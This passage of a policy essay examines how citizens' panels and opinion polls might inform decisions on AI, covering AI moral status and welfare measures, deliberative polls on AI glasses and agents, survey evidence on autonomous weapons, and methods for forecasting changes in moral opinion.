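Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, describe four possible futures, depending on whether AI is conscious and whether society believes that it is. They think the worst would be that AI is conscious and society denies it, and the second worst that society wrongly believes AI is conscious. *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle* argues that attributing too much to AI is the more likely mistake in the short term and is already doing damage, for instance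 when chatbots reinforce people's delusions. Both could be right, because the more likely mistake may be the less serious one.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 1 per cent, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. Both groups gave a median chance of only 60 per cent that we would be able to tell if such a system existed.

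Large majorities of the public (85 per cent) and the researchers (68 per cent) agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now. But the question did not say whom the safeguards should protect, and many respondents may have been thinking of humans. Both groups were divided on whether to protect the welfare of conscious AI systems for the systems' own sake. Among the public, 41 per cent said developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17 per cent of researchers. Only about 6 per cent of the invited researchers took part, so the sample may not be typical of the field.

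The median respondent in each group wanted to be about two-thirds sure that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. Birch thinks people should consider precautions at a much lower probability. But respondents in the public sample spent a median of only 18 minutes on the survey. After six days of evidence and argument, a panel might decide that two-thirds is far too high, or that Birch's probability is too low.

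Suppose scientists judge that a future AI model is a sentience candidate, and the panel has three options. The government could license companies that build such models on condition that they follow a code of practice, ban such models for five years, or require developers to let the model end abusive conversations. Birch gives the panel four tests, which he calls the PARC tests after their initials.

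- **Permissibility in principle.** Lawyers explain whether an option would violate anyone's absolute rights, and members may reject an option that departs too far from values they share.
- **Adequacy.** Experts estimate how far each option would reduce the risk, and members decide how much risk is acceptable. If the model might suffer during training, letting it leave conversations would not be enough.
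- **Reasonable necessity.** If licensing is adequate, the five-year ban may impose needless costs, such as delays to medical research.
- **Consistency.** Members ask whether they can reconcile the measure with their treatment of other risks, and whether it creates a new one. They might have to explain why a model deserves protection that lobsters do not get, or consider whether the protection will convince lonely users that a chatbot loves them.

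None of these tests requires the panel to decide whether the model is conscious or to predict whether people will believe it is.

### Welfare measures and personhood bans

Some developers and legislatures have acted on AI's moral status without holding a panel. Dreksler and colleagues note that Anthropic has begun assessing possible concerns about its models' welfare. In August 2025 the company allowed some Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations, and that November it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its publicly released models. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI at the time, had called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

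Several US states have moved in the other direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment. In 2024 Utah barred its courts and other government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare that AI systems are not sentient.

Anthropic's measures allow for future moral judgment going either way. They cost little, and the company can abandon them if they prove pointless, whereas it could not recover a model after deleting its weights. But the measures also favor one side, because a company that protects its model from abuse gives users a reason to think the model can suffer.

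The laws in Idaho and Utah could rest on a forecast that people will never want AI to have personhood. They could also rest on the more modest view that if people do come to want it, legislators should make the change, not judges. That view needs no forecast, and a later legislature can repeal the laws. The Ohio bill is harder to defend this way because it would settle by statute a factual question that scientists cannot answer.

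A state can also deny AI personhood and still protect its welfare. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property or being sued. It doesn't depend on the ability to feel, since companies have it. Dogs feel pain and are not legal persons, but states still punish cruelty to them. Dreksler and colleagues found a similar distinction in public opinion. Both of their samples supported civil and political rights for conscious AI least and basic protections somewhat more.

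A panel might therefore recommend precautions that are easy to adopt, without recognizing personhood. Bales and Gabriel hope for agreements like this, in which people support the same policy while still disagreeing about consciousness. But the policy they agree on may be weak. Adenitire, writing about animals, warns that Birch's search for consensus could produce a "lowest-common-denominator" standard of protection.

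### Deliberative polls on AI

In November 2025 Meta, which sells AI glasses, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) held a deliberative poll of 319 Americans. Participants met in small groups by video and questioned panels of experts. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. Support fell only from 18.2 to 16.0 per cent, so the main change, as in Korea, was that fewer people remained undecided or in the middle. Support for letting the wearer control all recording rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent.

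Another result should worry the labour regulator, because it means she cannot assume that a panel would want her to make the decision. The share of participants who wanted workplaces and schools to decide how people use AI glasses on their premises rose from 62.7 to 80.4 per cent, while support for leaving this to governments rose only from 30.4 to 36.0 per cent. The participants were not discussing software that employers impose on their staff, and they might answer differently about that.

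That same month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Six companies were involved, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. According to *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to this if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

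Neither exercise gave participants any power over the companies' products. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the poll on agents as "public consultation", and neither Meta nor Stanford mentions any commitment to follow the results. The companies did learn what informed people want, which may well influence what they build.

### Small panels and loaded questions

A panel of 150 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, even if everyone who is invited agrees to come, so a vote of 54 to 46 per cent does not show what a majority of the public would have concluded from the same evidence. A group making up 1 per cent of the population also has about a 22 per cent chance of having no member on the panel. Birch would let the panel add people from groups that a decision affects unusually severely. In the regulator's case, these should include call-centre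 staff who have worked under the software, both those who hate it and those who like it.

Organisers also influence the result by choosing the options. Climate Assembly UK, a national citizens' assembly on climate policy, voted on proposals drawn up by experts. Birch points out that these apparently left out radical plans such as the Green Party's carbon tax of £500 a tonne. Participants in the Meta poll could choose whether glasses should record automatically, ask permission or wait for an instruction, but not whether such glasses should be taken off the market.

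Stanford's figures from three Meta forums on AI between 2023 and 2025 are a further reason for caution. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. Participants may have learned about real benefits, or the undecided may have made up their minds. But a sponsor that sells AI has an obvious interest in this result, even though an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials for the glasses poll. A vendor of emotion-inferring software could fund a panel but should leave writing the question to someone else.

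### What happens to the advice

Two professors at McGill University, in an article republished by Stuff, complain that organisers usually bring the public in late, ask narrow questions and keep control of the outcome. They call this "participation-washing" and write, "Input that can be overruled is not governance." Their examples include a project in which Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a version of Claude.

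A deliberative poll may have little influence on legislation, as happened in Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the state's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The state then rewrote the law. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, the plan for the rewrite came from a group of business, education and consumer advocates that the governor had brought together. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the group's proposal became the basis of the new law. Citizens chosen by lot had no formal part in those negotiations.

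The McGill professors' conclusion is too broad, however, because a parliament that overrules a panel still has to answer to voters. A developer that pays for a panel does not, so it has more reason to bind itself in advance.

There is also a democratic objection to binding parliament. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people outside a panel have not heard its evidence, so asking them to defer to it is not much better than asking them to defer to experts. She imagines a panel deciding that the law should require everybody to be vegan when the public does not agree. Birch replies that his panels would answer narrower questions, starting from a duty people already accept, and that a referendum may be necessary if a recommendation conflicts with an elected government's central policies. His reply works quite well for precautions against suffering, but less well for emotional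 monitoring if people do not yet agree that employers owe their staff any emotional privacy.

Lafont's objection suggests that the debate has to extend beyond the panel, as it would on Sparrow's account of public conscience. Bales and Gabriel also want continuing deliberation across society, but they admit it can be slow and hard to sustain. The regulator could publish the panel's evidence and reasoning, and use only temporary measures while the wider debate continues.

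### People who are not in the room

A panel that meets in 2026 cannot include the public of 2036. Birch would let panels add representatives for beings that cannot speak for themselves, and somebody could also represent future workers. But that person would have to guess what those workers will think, so the panel would still depend on a forecast. The Meta poll asked participants to imagine a world ten years from now in which AI glasses are common. After deliberation, 71.2 per cent opposed automatic recording in that world, almost the same as the 72.7 per cent who opposed it today. Their view may be stable, or they may have applied their present values to the imagined future. Holding a new panel every few years would be more informative, since its members would have lived with the technology as it developed.

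A panel drawn from one country also leaves out people in other countries. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that Meta and Stanford held separate deliberations in five countries in 2024, with about 900 participants in all. Afterwards, 88.7 per cent of the Nigerian participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 63.8 per cent of the South Africans. Among the Americans who deliberated in 2025, the figure was 47.2 per cent. A panel in any one of these countries would have poorly predicted opinion in the others.

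The labour regulator can accept this, because her ban would apply only in her own country. A developer that sells worldwide has a harder problem. It can adjust some features for each country, and participants in both India and the United States preferred agents that adapt to local culture. But it cannot train a possibly sentient model for one country and not for another. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out options for involving citizens across the world, drawing on the idea of a global assembly. Such an assembly could advise on whether to build the model, but no world parliament exists to respond to its recommendation.

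## What polls on AI show about moral judgment

A polling company could put the labour regulator's question to several thousand workers within a week, whereas a citizens' panel takes months to organise and hears from a few hundred people at most. Campaigners, companies and governments already cite polls as evidence of what the public will tolerate from AI. But to support a forecast of moral consensus, a poll has to establish whether people think the software is wrong, rather than just dislike it, and whether they would still think so if it worked well. The best evidence on questions like these concerns autonomous weapons, which researchers have been asking the public about since at least 2013.

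### Majorities against autonomous weapons

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines decide whom to kill in war. Campaigners for a ban had argued that such weapons offend public conscience, and she wanted to test this. Of those surveyed, 55 per cent opposed the weapons, 26 per cent favoured them and 18 per cent were not sure. She also asked people to explain their answers in their own words, and many of those who were unsure leaned towards caution.

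The market research company Ipsos later put a similar question to people in many countries on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Opposition was 56 per cent across 23 countries in January 2017 and 61 per cent across 26 countries in December 2018. Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign, said public sentiment was "hardening". Opinion had barely moved by the third survey, in 28 countries at the end of 2020. Human Rights Watch reported 62 per cent opposition, while Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives 61.

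The earlier rise is hard to interpret. Ipsos had added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands in 2018, but opposition in those three countries also averaged 61 per cent, so they do not explain it. A slight revision to the question might. In less than two years, opposition rose 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell 10 in Russia. Either moral opinion can change that fast, which would make a ten-year forecast of it unreliable, or much of the change came from the wording or the samples, which in China, Turkey and Russia overrepresented richer people with internet access.

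In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019), respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons, and were then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Because the question was about use in war, a pacifist could answer "strongly oppose" without having any view about autonomy.

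Ipsos asked opponents what concerned them, and 66 per cent said the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Since 61 per cent of the sample were opponents, that is about 40 per cent of everyone surveyed, which is a large group but not the majority in the headline. Opponents could choose several answers, and 45 per cent chose technical failures. Someone who chose both might or might not object to a weapon that never failed.

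### Does context reveal conscience or manipulate it?

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how far opposition to autonomous weapons depends on what people hear about them. Among respondents who heard no argument, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Opposition was weaker among respondents who were told that the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives, or that they would protect American troops. He concluded that it was too early to claim, on the basis of public opposition, that autonomous weapons violate public conscience.

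Carpenter thought this conclusion did not follow. She argued that a researcher can get almost any answer by asking leading questions, and that finding out what people think requires asking neutrally and letting them give their reasons. Horowitz had given respondents only considerations that favour the weapons, and had not asked anyone to imagine that the weapons would kill more civilians or make wars more likely. Her main complaint was that military advantage is the wrong kind of reason. She thought he had in effect asked respondents to "turn their consciences off", because conscience is supposed to restrain people when something wrong would be useful.

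Horowitz replied that he had tested whether public opinion was stable, and found that it was not, but had not tried to measure public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons and may not have a real opinion until a pollster asks for one. They will form their views while politicians, officers and campaigners argue about the subject, so he thought an experiment that supplied such arguments was more realistic than a question asked without them. He added that no question is entirely neutral, and that people often struggle to put moral attitudes into words, which limits what researchers can learn from their explanations. He had left out arguments against the weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them without prompting.

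Carpenter has the better case about what the public thinks now, because answers people give after hearing only one side's best argument don't fairly reflect their consciences. Horowitz's method is better suited to forecasting what people will think after years of argument. But his experiment simulates a debate in which only supporters of the weapons speak, and a fair simulation would include their opponents.

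Their dispute also leaves room for an experiment that tells people autonomous weapons would kill fewer foreign civilians. Sparing those civilians is a moral reason to accept the weapons, whereas protecting one's own troops is largely a matter of self-interest. If opposition weakened, Carpenter's main complaint would not apply, because the respondents would still be using their consciences.

### A choice between two drones

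Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 999 American adults. Participants read about a United Nations-mandated force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had found a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could attack with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one drone and a computer program would choose it for the other, and either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants said which drone the commander should use.

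The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group learned nothing more, and only 7 per cent of its members chose the autonomous drone. Another read that past operations showed the two drones were equally likely to misidentify civilians. A third read this and also that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. Of the last two groups, one read that the piloted drone made modestly more of these mistakes, and the other read that it made many more.

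Telling participants that the risks were equal doubled the odds that they would choose the autonomous drone. When the piloted drone was modestly worse, the odds were about ten times as high as with equal risks. Starting from the original 7 per cent, these odds ratios imply that support rose to roughly 13 per cent with equal risks and 61 per cent when the autonomous drone had a modest advantage. A large advantage raised support to only about 66 per cent, which was not a statistically significant increase over a modest one.

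The effect of equal risks suggests that many people had assumed the autonomous drone was more dangerous. Rosendorf and colleagues checked this by asking 300 other Americans to estimate the risks. On average, respondents put the chance of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so the risk of error was only part of the objection.

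Concern about accountability made no measurable difference to people's choices. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose it. Concern for dignity, which is central to Human Rights Watch's argument against the weapons, mattered somewhat more. A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked the same participants whether, for example, only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People who scored high on such questions had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them seem to have set this concern aside when it was safer for civilians. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a program to kill someone than for a pilot to, but 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity.

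*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, although overall support for the weapons was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

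These results are a problem for a government that wants to ban autonomous weapons because it expects the public to condemn them. That forecast would assume that the weapons will remain worse than human pilots at telling civilians from fighters. If engineers make them at least as good, much of the expected consensus may never form, and people may even demand the weapons. Rosendorf and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore be unsustainable in the long run, although they also point out that the technology may never become that good.

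A government worried about errors can restrict the weapons as an ordinary precaution. The forecast would be a further reason to restrict them only if people were going to condemn even an accurate weapon, and the experiment gives much less reason to expect that.

The experiment also doesn't show that participants would oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, because they had to choose one of two drones for a strike that the commander was going to carry out. A person can choose the drone that will kill fewer villagers and still want a treaty that keeps autonomous weapons out of every army.

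### What other countries are building

People's answers also depend on what they think rival countries are doing. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, September 2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent.

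That is a 14-point rise without any new information about what the weapons do to their victims. Carpenter could fairly call this expediency. The rise still matters for a forecast because several countries are building the weapons, and the public of 2036 will probably know that.

The same people may still support international limits. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that support for autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Competition from other countries did not reduce support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. These views are consistent, since a person may want her country to have a weapon as long as others have it, but prefer that nobody had it. So a poll that finds majority support for building autonomous weapons does not show that the public would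 reject a treaty against them.

### Six military uses in nine countries

Most of these surveys concern a single kind of weapon, but for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Three did not involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

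The autonomous defence system ranked last in every country. This is the closest thing to a shared judgment in the literature, since the countries include China, Taiwan, Finland and the United States, whose governments see security very differently. But the system's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, so its last place does not show that people generally condemned it.

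The survey also asked how strongly people agreed, again from 1 to 7, that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. In some countries, the answers look strange compared with the ratings.

| Country | Agreement that machines should never decide | Rating of the autonomous defence system | Respondents who gave no rating of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
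| Britain | 6.13 | 3.89 | 23% |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 | 25% |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 | 22% |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 | 33% |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 | 20% |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 | 10% |

In Spain, for instance, people agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions, but on average they rated a machine that makes them as more appropriate than not. Some may have pictured the machine shooting down missiles or destroying empty vehicles. Jungherr and colleagues note that it was a defensive system and expect an offensive weapon would have provoked more principled opposition. Others may have agreed with a general principle without considering what it would rule out. The question about the principle was also easier to answer. In France, only about a tenth of respondents gave no answer to it, compared with a third for the question about the defence system.

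Agreement with a principle can be misleading as evidence of a coming consensus. Nearly everybody will agree that employers should respect their workers' dignity, but many of the same people may find it acceptable for a call centre to use software that detects when an operator is upset and offers her a break.

Jungherr and colleagues also combined three statements, including the one about machines never deciding, into a measure of principled opposition to autonomous killing. This measure was almost unrelated to how people rated the six uses overall. It predicted lower ratings of the autonomous defence system, but believing that AI benefits society predicted higher ratings of that system about four times as strongly. If this belief does increase support, which a single survey cannot establish, people could become more accepting of military AI simply because they came to like the AI they use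 at work and at home.

Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries rather than among people in the same country. Even a government that wanted to act only on its own citizens' moral views would therefore find them divided.

### Worry about AI in general

Polls on non-military AI mostly measure how people feel about AI as a whole, and in the United States those feelings tend to be negative. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in all of them. Feelings elsewhere are more mixed. In a 32-country Ipsos survey published in 2026,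 people in Europe and North America were more nervous, and people in Asia and Latin America were more excited.

These figures measure attitudes other than moral condemnation, so they don't show that a moral consensus against AI is beginning to form. For example, a call-centre worker whose employer is about to install emotion-inferring software may worry that it will cost her a bonus, want the employer to wait until a trial is over, or support a law that obliges employers to tell staff about it. She can hold any of these views without morally condemning the software, as she would if she thought that no employer had any right to track her feelings.

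The Quinnipiac question measures worry, which people can feel without condemning anything, as they do about earthquakes or surgery they have agreed to. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues shows that worry may have little to do with condemnation. Americans in that survey tended to agree that "unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity", with an average of 5.59 out of 7. Across the nine countries, however, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some people may want their own army to have AI because they find it dangerous and expect their enemies to use it. Others may regard AI as important, and so give high scores to both its risks and its uses.

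The AP-NORC question is about speed. Someone who says that AI is developing too fast might be content with the same systems if they arrived five years later, after schools and employers had adjusted. Such answers are a reason to consider delay, and a government may reasonably act on them as current public opinion, but they do not suggest that people will come to see the systems as wrong.

Support for a particular law is different again, because people can support it for unrelated reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns on AI policy, commissioned a poll of 2,200 American adults in March 2026 and reported that three quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. That is far more than the 48 per cent who had told Gallup they opposed developing autonomous weapons. The questions and dates differ, but the gap also makes sense because many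 people who want an army to have a weapon also want rules for using it.

People can also support somebody's right to refuse without sharing the objection. A person may defend a printer's right to turn down a party's leaflets and still vote for that party. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, published a poll taken on 25 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In it, 53 per cent of respondents thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, including by banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Only 29 per cent thought companies should have to give the military full access. The poll is useful evidence of whether the public accepts a developer's standing to refuse, which neither the company nor the government could settle by argument. It provides little evidence of what the public thinks about the weapons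 themselves.

Opinion was divided by party even on whether companies should be allowed to set such restrictions. Among Democrats, 58 per cent would allow it, compared with 43 per cent of Republicans. Among people who had heard of the dispute, half said penalising Anthropic was government overreach, and 35 per cent said it was necessary for national security.

### "Not yet" and "never"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition reverses the reasoning of a regulator who acts on expected consensus, because the restriction would last until the public approves. The signatories didn't need to predict what people would conclude, but they would need some way to tell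 when the public had agreed.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and people who would never accept it. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to prohibit it this year, because both groups want the same thing for now. It matters a great deal for forecasting opinion, because if scientists showed that such a system was safe, only the second group would still object. A majority can therefore oppose superhuman AI now even if most people would not oppose it permanently, and that majority could disappear without anyone changing their values.

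### Objections that would survive good news

Psychologists say that people moralise a practice when they start to see it as a matter of right and wrong instead of taste or convenience. Some moralised objections are also absolute, meaning that a person would keep them however large the benefits and however small the risks. An expected moral consensus would be most secure if it consisted of absolute objections, because no improvement to the product would weaken them.

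But a moral objection can depend on outcomes. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) sort attitudes to autonomous weapons by whether people hold them as moral convictions, and by whether they concern the weapons themselves or the consequences of using them. Suppose two women oppose autonomous weapons out of moral conviction, one because she believes a machine must never decide to kill, and the other because she believes it is wrong to use weapons that kill more civilians than necessary. If the weapons become more accurate than soldiers, the first will still oppose them, but the second may decide that it is wrong not to use them. In two surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, but that people's reasons for opposing the weapons varied and some of their attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

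Some judgments about weapons do not seem to depend only on such calculations. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) asked Americans to judge military strikes that varied in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most, but people also relied heavily on fixed ideas about particular types of weapon. This suggests that a taboo can influence people even when they have casualty figures, though it does not show that autonomous weapons will become taboo.

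The surveys give only a rough idea of how many people already object to autonomous weapons whatever the consequences. About 40 per cent of Ipsos respondents in 2018 opposed the weapons and said that they crossed a moral line. In the drone experiment, about a third of participants still wanted the human pilot when he was much more likely than the autonomous drone to hit civilians. Some of that third may not have believed the figures, and some people who switched to the autonomous drone may have considered it the lesser of two evils. Still, the two estimates are fairly close, and neither is a majority. The near-universal agreement that machines should never decide over life and death probably overstates how many people object absolutely, since the ratings of the defence system suggest that many would make exceptions.

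A government that expects a minority of 40 per cent to become a broad consensus needs a reason to think the others will be persuaded, and these polls do not provide one. The minority can still grow, and an absolute objection may be correct even if only a minority holds it. People who change their minds after hearing about civilian deaths do not thereby show that their original opposition was shallow, since learning that a weapon spares lives is a good reason to reconsider.

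The labour regulator could design a more useful poll than most of these. Suppose 70 per cent of workers tell her they oppose emotion-inferring software. She could then ask them whether they would still object if it made no mistakes, if staff could refuse it without penalty, and if managers never saw anyone's individual scores. Perhaps 30 per cent of all workers would still object. The other 40 per cent object only to features that a vendor or an employer could change. If improvements satisfied half of them by 2036, opposition would fall to 50 per cent, and workers would be evenly split instead of reaching the consensus the regulator expected.

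The answers would also help her choose a measure. If most of the 40 per cent would drop their objection once staff could refuse, she has evidence for requiring consent, and she can act on it as workers' current view.

People are not always good at predicting their own reactions, so she should put the questions separately to workers who have used the software. She should also ask those who like it whether they would still approve if employers used the scores to decide whom to dismiss. If she tested only the objections, she would make the mistake Carpenter accused Horowitz of making, and would learn only how far opposition can fall.

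## Whether changes in moral opinion can be predicted

The labour regulator can learn from a careful poll what workers object to in 2026 and which objections a better product would remove, but her forecast is about 2036. People have tried to predict changes in moral opinion by looking for warning signs in accepted practices, measuring the arguments on each side, extending past trends and, more recently, asking language models. Some of these methods predict better than guessing, though mostly over periods much shorter than ten years. Even an accurate forecast that people will condemn the software may be weak evidence that it is wrong.

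### Appiah's three signs

In 2010 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked in The Washington Post which of our practices our descendants will find as hard to understand as we find slavery, lynching and the denial of votes to women. He proposed three signs that a practice will be condemned. The first, quoted in Oxfam's *What will future generations condemn us for?*, is that people have already heard the arguments against it. Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots* quotes the other two. Defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of answering the moral arguments, and supporters avoid facts that might trouble them, as people who wore cotton avoided thinking about the slaves who grew it. Appiah expected future generations to condemn American prisons, factory farming, the way we warehouse the elderly and our treatment of the environment.

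The signs fit slavery well, but Appiah was looking back at practices that people came to condemn. A forecaster also needs to know how often the signs appear in practices that people went on accepting. Lending at interest shows all three signs, yet most people accept it. Moralists condemned it for centuries, lenders replied that trade could not do without it, and few savers today think about what happens to borrowers who default.

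Suppose that people later condemn 20 out of 100 disputed practices, and that the signs were present in 18 of those 20 but also in 40 of the other 80. A historian who studies only the 20 will find the signs in 90 per cent of them. Somebody who uses the signs to predict which of the 100 will be condemned will pick out 58 and be right about 18 of those, or 31 per cent. That is better than the 20 per cent expected from picking at random, but much lower than the historian's 90 per cent.

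Knowing the outcome also affects how we classify the arguments. Slaveholders argued on moral grounds that slavery was good for the enslaved and that the Bible permitted it. We easily dismiss these arguments as excuses because they are no longer respectable. An observer in 1850 had to tell moral arguments from excuses without knowing the outcome, as does anyone who applies the second sign to meat-eating now.

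The signs also work better for old practices than for new ones. A call centre that bought emotion-inferring software last year cannot defend it as a tradition, and most workers have not yet heard the arguments against it.

### How arguments move opinion

Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and several colleagues have developed a more exact version of Appiah's first sign, which they call moral argument theory. They start from the premise that arguments from harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. The side of an issue that is better supported by arguments from harm, fairness and liberty has an "argument advantage", and they predict that it will gain supporters.

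*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism with a small mathematical model. Suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives are each evenly divided on an issue, and everybody hears an argument from one person picked at random. In each group, about 250 opponents will hear a supporter and about 250 supporters will hear an opponent. If both sides persuade 8 per cent of the conservatives on the other side who hear them, 20 conservatives switch in each direction and the split stays even. But if supporters have the argument advantage among liberals, they might persuade 8 per cent of the liberal opponents who hear them, while opponents persuade only 4 per cent of the liberal supporters who hear them. Then 20 liberals become supporters and 10 become opponents, which leaves 510 liberal supporters. In the next round everybody is slightly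 more likely to hear a supporter, so conservative opinion starts to move towards support too.

In 2019 Strimling's group compared this idea with 44 years of American polling. Positions that people linked more strongly to harm and fairness had gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and the stronger the link, the faster support had grown. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* says the researchers studied 74 issues. It quotes Strimling as saying that opinion on same-sex marriage moved so fast because supporters argued from fairness, while opponents relied on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and pornography moves slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. A later study, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends across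 35 American policies, where 1 would be a perfect match.

These studies concern change over time, not just differences between issues. But they explain changes that had already happened, so hindsight is a worry too. People who rate the arguments today may think the losing side's arguments are weak because that side lost. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports that people who disagree about an issue still largely agree on which arguments support which side, which removes part of this worry. However, all the raters judged the arguments after most of the change had taken place.

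### Forecasts made in advance

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) committed to forecasts for 102 moral opinions before the next General Social Survey results came out. Participants had read each question and picked the arguments that could justify each side from a list of general ones, such as "someone acts unfairly". The researchers converted the difference between the two sides' arguments into a predicted direction and speed of change. They compared their forecasts with two simpler ones, one that each opinion would continue its past trend and one that no opinion would change.

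The survey, which the pandemic delayed from 2020 to 2021, included 60 of the 102 opinions. The typical errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in percentage points.

| Forecast based on | Right about direction | Typical error | Right about direction, 14 opinions left out | Typical error, 14 opinions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 68% | 5.4 | 76% | 4.0 |
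| Past trends | 60% | 5.4 | 61% | 4.3 |
| No change | – | 5.7 | – | 4.6 |

The forecasts got the direction right 68 per cent of the time, clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their advantage in size of error is much smaller. Some of the error probably comes from changes to the survey, which switched from in-person interviews to an online form and saw its response rate fall from 60 to 17 per cent. Strimling and his co-authors also point to the attack on the US Capitol and the protests after the murder of George Floyd, which seem to have moved opinion suddenly on police violence, racism and free speech. Their forecasts were much better when they left out the 14 opinions connected with those events, but they had not planned to do so, and nobody in 2018 could have known which opinions to leave out.

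Arguments may predict opinion better over longer periods, because the effects of single events fade while the arguments continue to influence people. In a test on past data, the researchers used polls up to 2010 to predict opinion in 2018. Their typical error was 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change. However, the test again relied on argument ratings from later years. Their published forecasts run to 2030, which will allow a proper test over a decade.

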